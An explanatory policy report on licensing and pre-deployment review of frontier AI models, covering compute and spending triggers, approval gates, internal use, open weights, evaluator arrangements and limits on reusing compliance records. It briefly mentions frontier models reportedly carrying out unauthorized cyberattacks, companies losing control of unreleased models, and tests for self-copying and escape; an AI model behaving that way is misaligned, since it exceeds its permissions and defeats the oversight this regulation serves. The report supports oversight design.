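# Licensing and pre-deployment checks for frontier AI models, and the legal limits on reusing compliance records

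## What licensing and pre-deployment checks are, and why their records matter

Licensing means that a company may not train or release certain AI models until a public authority gives permission. The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Laws define this group differently, often by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Pre-deployment checks are a broader category that includes any testing or review of a model before release, whether or not the reviewer can forbid the release. Aircraft and medicines already need a regulator's permission. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types, calls this method "approval regulation". A firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's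 explicit approval, which it earns through experiments that demonstrate the product's safety.

In December 2026, the US federal government still relied on voluntary arrangements for AI models. President Trump and the heads of several leading technology companies had signed an accord in September that centered on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Members of Congress had proposed several stricter plans, including a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

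### One finished model under five arrangements

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes training as starting with a program full of random numbers and running huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialized chips until it can write software and solve math problems. The developer's engineers already use the model for their own coding, which is called internal use. The developer now wants to release it, which would let outsiders use it through a website or an app. It could also publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it without the developer's involvement. Worryingly, the developer's own tests show that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software.

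Under voluntary testing, the developer decides whether outsiders examine its model and what they see, and it can release the model whatever they find. It might invite the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 follows this pattern. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order tells agencies to build a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it expressly states that the framework is not to be read as mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. A company with government contracts to lose may still find it hard to refuse. A formally voluntary review becomes de facto licensing when developers cannot in practice decline or ignore it.

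Under a duty to notify, a developer must give officials certain information about a model but can still decide whether to release it. The filing might summarize the model's risks and the developer's plan for managing them, and the developer could put the model on sale the same afternoon. Officials would learn about the flaw-finding ability but could do nothing about it under that law alone. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes of this kind, with duties around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

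When a test is mandatory but the government has no veto, the developer must give the model to government staff or an independent evaluator (a private body that the government registers or licenses to assess developers and their models). They test the model's ability to find flaws and report the results. The developer must wait for them to finish, but may then release the model even if the results alarm them. The test still has some force because a court or a large customer may later read the report and learn that the company released the model despite a warning.

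Under a license, the developer cannot release the model until the authority approves it, whereas under the other arrangements the model can eventually be released even if the authority does nothing. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep outsiders from misusing the ability. The authority can attach conditions, such as monitoring after release, and can later withdraw its permission. The American AI Security Act, one of the 2026 bills, would generally require developers to carry out the recommendations of the National Security Agency (NSA) before release, but would let them proceed if the government missed its own deadline.

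Under an emergency order, by contrast, the developer releases the model without asking anyone, and the authority can halt it after finding that it poses a grave danger. Officials then have to prove the danger, possibly after the harm has begun. *Certified Safe* illustrates the difference with an episode from American drug law. In 1937 a company tested a new liquid strep medicine for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poisonous antifreeze compound. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people had died by the time they finished. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. An AI model can be harder to recall than a drug, because once a developer has published the model's weights, an order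 to the developer doesn't reach the copies on other people's machines.

### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing AI development to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. Senator John Kennedy had asked each witness for two or three reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can withdraw the license. He also wanted audits by independent experts and set tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other machines. He did not think the models available then needed any of this. When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him, he linked the need for the scheme to the approach of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of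 mental work.

Among the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted an FDA-style safety review before wide release and a monitoring agency that could recall products afterwards, in effect combining a license with an emergency order. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought rules should apply to particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and that existing agencies could enforce many of them. Hirono doubted that this would work for a general-purpose tool, since the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Outside the hearing, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that Altman's plan was not yet ready for use.

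That September the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for legislation. Under the outline, companies would register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, according to the text from Blumenthal's office.

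Researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developed the idea in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). They considered licensing alongside two milder tools, voluntary certification and penalties after a violation. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. By December 2026, AP was reporting that frontier models had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. This is stronger evidence of possible large-scale harm than of the inadequacy of other approaches, because an attack by an unlicensed model does not show whether a milder rule would have prevented it.

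Anderljung and colleagues also separated a deployment license, which a developer would need before wide release, from a development license, which it would need before training. A deployment license resembles drug approval, which allows sales only after proper testing. The argument for adding a development license is that things can go wrong before wide release. Thieves can steal a model before its release, or insiders can leak it. A restricted release can also fail. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on multiple websites. Employees and paid testers use models before the public does, and a company may never release a model if it earns more by using it to create other products. American law has some precedents for requiring permission this early. Experimental aircraft need a special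 certificate before anyone tests them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and go through security assessments.

In Smith's example of how the stages could fit together, Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need a second license to train a model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. He noted that a legislature could instead require a single license at release, conditional on how safely the developer had trained the model. That would be simpler to run, but it would not cover a model that was stolen or used only internally.

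By May 2025 Altman's emphasis had changed, and he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. Others have pushed the debate back toward requiring permission, particularly before release. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), joined other organizations in asking Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally. On November 30 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline that would require risk assessments before training or internal deployment and let the government block models that fail safety tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the plan and the objection of critics who want a ban on superintelligent AI instead.

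### Compliance records and their reuse

Whichever arrangement a legislature picks, the people who know most about a model's faults work for the company that wants to release it. To judge the flaw-finding model, an examiner needs the logs of the test in which it broke into a practice network, the list of flaws it found, an account of the safeguards that failed, and the names of everyone who can access the weights. An outside team is unlikely to rediscover all of this in 30 days. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", which would let them see a great deal of internal information.

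When the law demands such material, it becomes a compliance record, meaning any document or data that someone creates, keeps or hands over because a regulatory regime requires it. Stricter regimes produce more of these records. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would make developers of the largest models write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside verification. Each of these duties would create records. Some of the license conditions that Smith recommends, such as programs against insider threats and monitoring of what users type into a model, would add records about employees and members of the public.

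Many people outside the licensing authority could use such a file. If the model's break-in spread from the practice network to a real one, a prosecutor might use the log as evidence of a computer crime and the dates on the emails as evidence of what managers knew. An intelligence service would value a list of unrepaired software flaws. Staff vetting forms may give nationality and visa status, which interest immigration officers, and a training run's budget would show a tax authority what the company spent and where. Competitors would want the training methods, and anyone suing the company would want its private estimate of the risk. Legislators want documents too. After the November 2026 elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress, Senator Ed Markey suggested that many subpoenas would follow, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies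 among the subjects on which lawmakers have promised oversight.

Reuse means using a compliance record for a purpose other than the one the authority collected it for. Some reuse is plainly in the public interest, such as reporting proof of fraud found in a license file. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a good deal of sharing. Their licensing body would cooperate with other enforcers, Congress would consider giving state attorneys general parallel powers, and the public would have a database of models and serious incidents. Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious. They advised regulators to collect only what they clearly need, set rules on how long they keep it, and let few officials see it. But they were concerned with adversaries and leaks, and good computer security does not stop another department from lawfully requesting the records.

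Reusing compliance records can weaken the checks themselves by discouraging people from writing things down. An engineer who expects a prosecutor to read an incident report has a reason to shorten it, or to discuss the incident by phone instead. A licensing authority can punish omissions and refuse to decide on an incomplete application, but it can only ask about things it has some reason to suspect. Voluntary testing is more vulnerable because a nervous company can decline to take part. ARI and its co-signatories complain that AI companies have not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. That complaint comes from advocates and doesn't establish whether the companies feared prosecutors, rivals or bad press, and limits on reuse would ease only some of those fears.

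A legal firewall is a set of binding rules that keeps compliance records from disclosure or use outside their stated purpose. But with a firewall in place, a business might never learn that a model had entered its network, and voters would find it harder to tell whether the authority did its job.

Such a firewall can contain a disclosure ban, a use restriction or both. A disclosure ban bars the authority from giving the record to anyone else, including prosecutors and members of the public who ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. By itself, the ban does little once a copy has leaked, and if it binds only the authority, the developer's own copy can still be subpoenaed. A use restriction forbids a particular use of the record no matter who holds it, so the prosecutor could not show the incident report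 to a jury even after finding it in a newspaper. But if a competitor has already learned a training method from the record, a use restriction cannot undo that.

The difference between restricting disclosure and restricting use matters most when one agency does two jobs. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA, whose main work is intelligence, would examine models for their ability to help with serious cyberattacks. A list of unrepaired flaws could then pass from safety testing to intelligence work within the agency. A rule against sharing records with outsiders would not cover that transfer, but a restriction on use would. Even that restriction may be too narrow if it covers only the document itself, because it would allow derivative use, in which an investigator treats the record as a lead and never produces it. For example, a prosecutor could read an incident report and call the engineer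 named on its first page without ever producing the report.

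## Which models and activities would need permission

A licensing law needs a trigger, which determines who must apply, and a gate, the point at which they need permission. The four main triggers are the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue or research spending, the model's measured abilities, and an official's decision to name a particular model. The gate can come before training, before the company's own staff use the model, before a limited release, or before public release.

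### Training compute

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), which brings extra duties for its developer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer should estimate the compute itself before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold.

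For a standard language model, the estimate is a single multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The number of operations needed to train a model is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the model's weights and a token is a word or part of a word. The computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, which makes six. A model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). It would need permission under a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ but not under one with a threshold of 10²⁶, which several American proposals have used. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeds both thresholds. Companies already train at this scale. Epoch AI, a research organization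 that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. Training the 300-billion-parameter model takes about 120 days on 10,000 chips that each peak at 989 trillion operations a second and run at 35% of that speed. An inspector could check the number of chips and days against invoices, but the 35% is harder to verify from outside. When Epoch AI estimates other companies' training runs, it assumes 15% to 35% for the main stage. At 15%, the same chips would have performed only 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in those 120 days. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a model whose true total was slightly over the threshold.

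### What the compute estimate misses

The formula counts only the tokens that a model learns from. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to favor the better ones. Producing and grading the attempts takes compute that the formula leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported that industry observers put all the work after the main training run at 10 to 20% of the compute budget, compared with about 1% when thresholds first appeared. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the European line. If that is only 80% of the total, the model took 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the line. Counting hardware can avoid this undercount.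 *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, counts 32 extra chips that ran the grader throughout each reinforcement-learning stage.

More careful counting does not solve a larger problem, which is that reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability without a new large training run. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its models improved only through later training. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its main training run would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, by the reckoning of Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

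A developer can also get more out of a finished model, without adding to its training compute, by letting it work longer on each question or by having it try many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found no mention of run-time compute in the EU threshold, an American reporting threshold since revoked, or a British code of practice. In Ansari's example, an ability that would require 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one. Long run times are expensive, which may limit who can use such an ability at first. Epoch AI argues that new, harder tasks often cost more per answer, but that the cost of any fixed capability then falls fast.

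Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on a larger model's outputs. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula. The European Commission lets the student's developer leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The developer must still count the compute used to generate the training text, unless that text is public.

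Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further for a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the Commission's guideline, an outside company becomes responsible for a model it modifies if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, while ordinary fine-tuning would take less than 3.6 × 10²³. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

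Better methods also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that now takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take less than 10²⁵ within two years. The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That gap shows how quickly other developers catch up, but not how much compute they needed.

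A fixed compute threshold may miss some dangerous models, and it will cover many unremarkable ones as training compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. An authority with only enough experts to examine ten models properly could not examine two hundred as thoroughly. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, but as of April the Commission had not committed to an update that experts and EU governments had urged (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory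 threshold a looming test*).

*The Closing Window* (2026) says a training threshold is effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many small sites, threatens the first condition, and all the shortcuts above threaten the second. Compute still works as a first filter, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed. They wanted rules to cover models that *could* have dangerous abilities, because developers need to take many precautions before anyone knows whether a model has them.

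### Revenue and research spending

A law can also apply to companies instead of particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company's accountants can provide this figure, auditors can check it, and the company can estimate it in advance from its budget. A company above the threshold would be covered even if its models were capable but small enough to stay under a FLOP limit. The law can also address risks that aren't specific to one model, such as careless staff vetting or weak protection for a training method that a foreign government would like to steal.

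Revenue is a weaker signal of danger. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing has no revenue, while a large retailer with high revenue may train only small models. Revenue is more useful for exempting small firms. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* defines frontier models by a combination of compute, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and exempts very small companies based on revenue or research spending. It leaves the amounts open.

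Companies might divide their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could cope, since banking and labor law already have tests for firms under common control and few companies can claim to be at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to another problem: if dangerous abilities spread widely, a small firm could fine-tune somebody else's powerful model while spending far less than $1 billion. A spending trigger also doesn't determine which of a company's models need approval, so it suits licensing the firm, as with a bank, better than permitting a particular release.

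### Measured capability and official designation

Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to measuring the risks the law is meant to reduce. The developer, a government agency or an independent evaluator might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. But they can only test a model that already exists, so the results come too late to decide who needs permission to train one.

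Test results depend on the tools and time the testers give the model, so a low score may only mean that they didn't try hard enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a capability trigger would reward developers for not investigating their own models. A legislature could weaken that incentive by making the tests compulsory for every developer above a compute or spending threshold. Public test questions can end up in training data. A secret test, such as the classified benchmark of Executive Order 14409, avoids this but makes it harder for a developer to predict whether the law will cover its model.

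A relative standard has a different weakness, which is that it can stop covering models that are still dangerous. The AI Act's underlying definition covers capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This keeps the group small as the frontier moves, but a model that could help with a biological weapon may fall outside the definition when better models appear.

An official can instead designate a model directly. The European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria in an annex to the AI Act. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation suits small models with unexpected, alarming abilities. However, the official may learn about a model only after its release. Developers also can't plan around a decision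 that depends on an official's judgment, and they have a reason to lobby over it.

Most of these failures are reasons to combine triggers, but the effect depends on whether a model must meet every condition or only one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, started with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A later amendment added that the training compute must also have cost at least $100 million, so that falling prices would not bring small developers under the law. Requiring both conditions reduced the number of models the bill would cover, whereas requiring either one would have extended it to expensive models below 10²⁶.

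### Four possible gates

Before training, an authority can review only a plan, which covers the expected compute, the data, the security around the weights and what the developer promises to do if tests go badly. Refusing permission at this stage prevents theft and internal misuse of the model as well as later harms, but the authority has to predict abilities that nobody can measure yet.

A licensing law also has to define a training run. If SemiAnalysis is right about GPT-4o, a license requirement for new large runs would have covered that model but not o1, o3 or GPT-5. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a company does to a model after the main run as part of the same model's life, with duties that continue throughout. A licensing law could take this approach and require fresh approval before a major round of reinforcement learning.

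Requiring permission before internal use gives examiners a model to test before employees connect it to the company's own systems. The requirement also covers models that the company never releases.

Before a limited release, examiners can test the model together with the safeguards customers will encounter. If the developer then offers it to a few dozen security firms through its own servers, it can learn from real use and cut off access when something goes wrong. The law would need to define a limited release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model reaches the market when a company first supplies it commercially in the EU, whether through an online connection, a download or a copy on a customer's machines. A developer can cut off online access in minutes, but it may never recover a copy on a customer's machines.

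Requiring permission for public release gives the authority the most evidence and interferes least with research. By then, though, the company's staff may have used the model for months. The company will also have spent money developing it and perhaps announced a launch date, so the authority will feel pressure to approve.

### Why internal use is hard to cover

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared four sets of rules: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, the California and New York statutes, and a proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They explain that the version of a model used inside a company can be riskier than the one customers see. Developers often give researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They may also let a model edit the company's code, direct other models or launch training runs.

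A model used only inside its developer's company has no release date. It can start as one engineer's experiment and become something the whole company relies on without anyone deciding to deploy it. California and New York require large developers to review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither statute defines "extensively". The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying doesn't apply to models used only internally.

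A model also keeps changing after it is assessed. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and spends February retraining it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be able to do far more, although each change looked minor at the time. Different teams can develop their own versions too. Requiring a license for every update would stop ordinary engineering, but if only the first version needed one, the license would soon cover a model that nobody uses any more.

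Officials may not even know that an internally used model exists, because internal use doesn't generate the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that a public release does. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which the authority needs to know a model's compute and uses to show that the law applies, but can't demand that information until it has done so. Under New York's registration requirement, officials know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running.

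A workable permission rule for internal use would probably have to depend on events that leave a record, such as giving a model the power to change important code or start a training run. The EU's code of practice partly does this by naming new tools and additional run-time compute as events that can require an updated report, but the company judges whether the change is material. The Commission's guidelines also count a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Lawyers could dispute whether this covers a model that only helps with research. A broad rule could also slow useful experiments, including work on making the models safer.

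### Open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off. It has no such control over copies of published weights, so withdrawing its license would only stop it from distributing more copies. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, which can remove the model's built-in safeguards, as Ansari notes, although controls on an outside platform may survive. Examiners would therefore need to test both the version the developer plans to publish and what a skilled person could turn it into by removing its safeguards and training it further.

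A national license has limited reach because Americans can download a Chinese open-weight model even if its developer never applied to an American authority. If the lag of six to seven months reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* holds, refusing to license a closed model in the United States might delay wide access to a given cyber ability by only about half a year. That could still give software companies enough time to fix many of the flaws the model can find.

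Restricting open weights would also make it harder for researchers and small companies to study and adapt these models. EU law exempts many open-source models from some paperwork in recognition of this benefit, but does not extend the exemption to models with systemic risk. A licensing law could require separate approval for publishing a model's weights, so that a developer that could not show the weights were safe to publish might still offer the model through its own servers.

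## How an application would be tested and decided

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed academic design for an AI license. The design has five phases: planning, preparation for training, training, testing, and use after release. A hypothetical agency, the Federal AI Administration, has to approve a document or an action before the developer can move on. Later proposals use parts of this design but differ on who can stop a release and what happens when the agency is slow.

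Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model had applied under this schematic before training it.

### Before training

The developer first tells the agency how much compute it plans to use. If this exceeds the schematic's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer needs a Training Authorization. For most projects of this size, the agency appoints a board of its own senior officials and independent machine-learning experts to review the developer's file at each later stage.

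The application has five parts. The developer describes the model and the product it plans to offer, and gives a schedule with the exact number of training operations. It predicts how well the model will score at several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. It lists its safety measures, which must still work if the model turns out somewhat more capable than predicted. Finally, it shows that its data centers can keep thieves out. The agency uses the predictions to decide how much security to require, so a developer pays for protection it doesn't need if it predicts too much ability and risks a forced pause if it predicts too little.

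Training is unlawful until the agency approves it, so a developer who gets no answer cannot legally begin. Under the American drug law of 1938, by contrast, a new drug could be sold unless the FDA rejected it as unsafe within 60 days. Congress extended that period to 180 days in 1962.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in the training check. Developers would begin by notifying the government of planned frontier training runs. A slow agency would not delay runs at this stage because developers would not need its approval. As the risks grew, developers might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, some runs could need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches do.

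### During training

While the model trains, inspectors check that the developer is following the approved plan, and the developer tests each checkpoint. If, for example, the developer had predicted that the half-trained model would solve 10 to 30% of a set of hacking exercises, but it solved 45%, the developer would have to revise its later predictions, and the agency could demand tighter security. The board could stop the run in an extreme case, such as a model that matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training.

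Over the same months, the agency and the developer agree on what the finished model must pass. The agency leads the work on the Certification Basis, a list of requirements for release, and the developer leads the planning of experiments to show that the model meets each one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes very exact requirements for aircraft. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs must also meet special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For an AI model, an ability that appears at a checkpoint could lead to a special condition. If a model learned to browse the internet by itself, its developer might have to show that the model obeys the instructions websites give to automated visitors.

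### Tests and the written file

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. Examiners might connect the flaw-finding model to hacking tools, train away its tendency to refuse, and count the practice networks it breaks into. Safeguard tests measure whether outsiders could use those capabilities through the product. Examiners pose as customers and try to trick the model into helping or get past its filters. *Certified Safe* recommends that testing methods match the planned release, so if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, examiners should fine-tune it too.

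The developer runs most of the experiments, and the agency checks them. Agency staff get full access to the trained model, including its weights, so they can repeat any experiment the developer could run. They repeat a sample without revealing in advance which ones, and they can add private tests. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that cut emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI developer could similarly show examiners a safer model than the one it releases. Volkswagen's deception came out after an employee defied instructions and told regulators, which is one reason the proposal protects whistleblowers.

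The developer then has to turn the results into a written argument. Goal structuring notation, a common format in other safety-critical industries, starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. For the flaw-finding model, the broad claim might be that its release will not give outsiders serious help in breaking into networks. Supporting claims might be that the filter blocks harmful requests, that business customers cannot switch it off, and that thieves cannot reach the weights. Even if all of these were true, the broad claim could still be false if nobody had considered users who split an attack into innocent-looking questions.

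*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in using safety cases to decide whether to release a model. Some rules already require companies to explain in a report on the model why they chose to proceed. Licensing would let an official reject those reasons.

### The decision and the deadline

If the board cannot verify that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more evidence or conclude that the model fails. The developer can then change the model, which requires repeating a large sample of the earlier tests, or ask for a narrower release. For example, the flaw-finding model might fail as a public product but pass as a service for a few vetted security firms. Approval comes with a deployment card that states how the developer may offer the model, and any other deployment is illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring or an emergency shutdown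 procedure.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed mandatory testing of the most capable models by CAISI before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not veto a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique, objects that this deadline rule is weakest when CAISI has the most work.

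Suppose the law allows 45 days and CAISI has one team, which needs 30 days for each model. Three developers apply on the same day. At the deadline, the team has finished the first model, is halfway through the second, and has not started the third. Under OpenAI's rule, all three developers could release their models on day 45. Khan suggests either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. A 30-day extension would let the team finish the second model but not the third. Treating silence as refusal would hold back the second and third models until the team had finished testing them, but it would also let an understaffed or hostile agency block a model by doing nothing. An extension with a final date and a written explanation limits both the release of models before testing is finished and the agency's power to block them through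 inaction, but it only works if the agency has enough staff to finish in time.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) offers several options for blocking unsafe models. Officials could block a model if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if the evaluator got too little time or access. They could also block it if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The framework suggests that this power could be limited by requiring the agency to get a court order and by barring it from relying on its own view of the risk. With both limits in place, a model could be released unless a court ordered otherwise, and officials who thought a properly conducted evaluation had missed the danger would have no ground for stopping it.

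### After release

Under the schematic, the agency and the developer keep testing a released model with the newest techniques, because better tools can make an old model more capable. The developer reports harmful incidents and near misses, and inspectors visit its sites. If the developer fine-tunes the model to fix a safety problem, it notifies the agency and may have to repeat some of the tests while the model stays in use.

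*Certified Safe* does not require regular renewal because the frontier moves so fast. Approval continues until the agency suspends or revokes it, so a model that officials neglect stays available. A license with an expiry date would make the developer return with new evidence, but the legislature would have to decide whether the old license stays valid while a renewal is pending. Anthropic's proposal would get some of the same effect through recurring reports. Developers would publish an assessment of their models every six months, certify each year that they follow their own safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

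If an inspection finds problems, the agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke its approval. In aviation, the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024 until inspectors could examine them. Anthropic's framework includes the option of limiting access to released models in extreme cases. Temporary orders could take effect before a court ruled, but would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld them.

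Anthropic also suggests letting developers challenge penalties and restrictions through a fast court process. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues more generally that the procedures built into approval regulation give aggrieved developers enough legal protection. Speed matters because a developer that wins after 18 months may have a license for an obsolete model. The law also has to settle whether the model stays online during the challenge, since leaving it up lets attackers keep using it and taking it down cuts off customers who rely on it. A developer whose application has stalled needs a different remedy. American courts can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but they usually leave the decision itself to the agency.

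### Government testers or paid evaluators

The government has classified intelligence, secure computers and specialists in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but Khan notes that it lacks the developers' methods and staff. A House draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing to strain that budget more than the cost of running the tests. CAISI would probably have to hire from the companies it examines, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon staff can return to those companies. Private evaluators may be able to pay more than CAISI, but Anthropic acknowledges that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

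Government testers can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or attacks, but Khan says the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to do this routinely do not exist in usable form. Outside evaluators see what the law or a contract entitles them to. Under Anthropic's proposal, they would get an unredacted copy of the developer's latest risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish their own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk, but could not reveal confidential information.

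An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that evaluators be paid from a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers don't rely on developers' money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

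Publicly funded testing can still involve conflicts of interest. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for advanced cyber ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. In Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests keeping the government's AI Security Institute separate from an independent regulator and having it inform the regulator's work. Because the institute's testers would not have issued the license, they would have less reason to defend it when new evidence appears.

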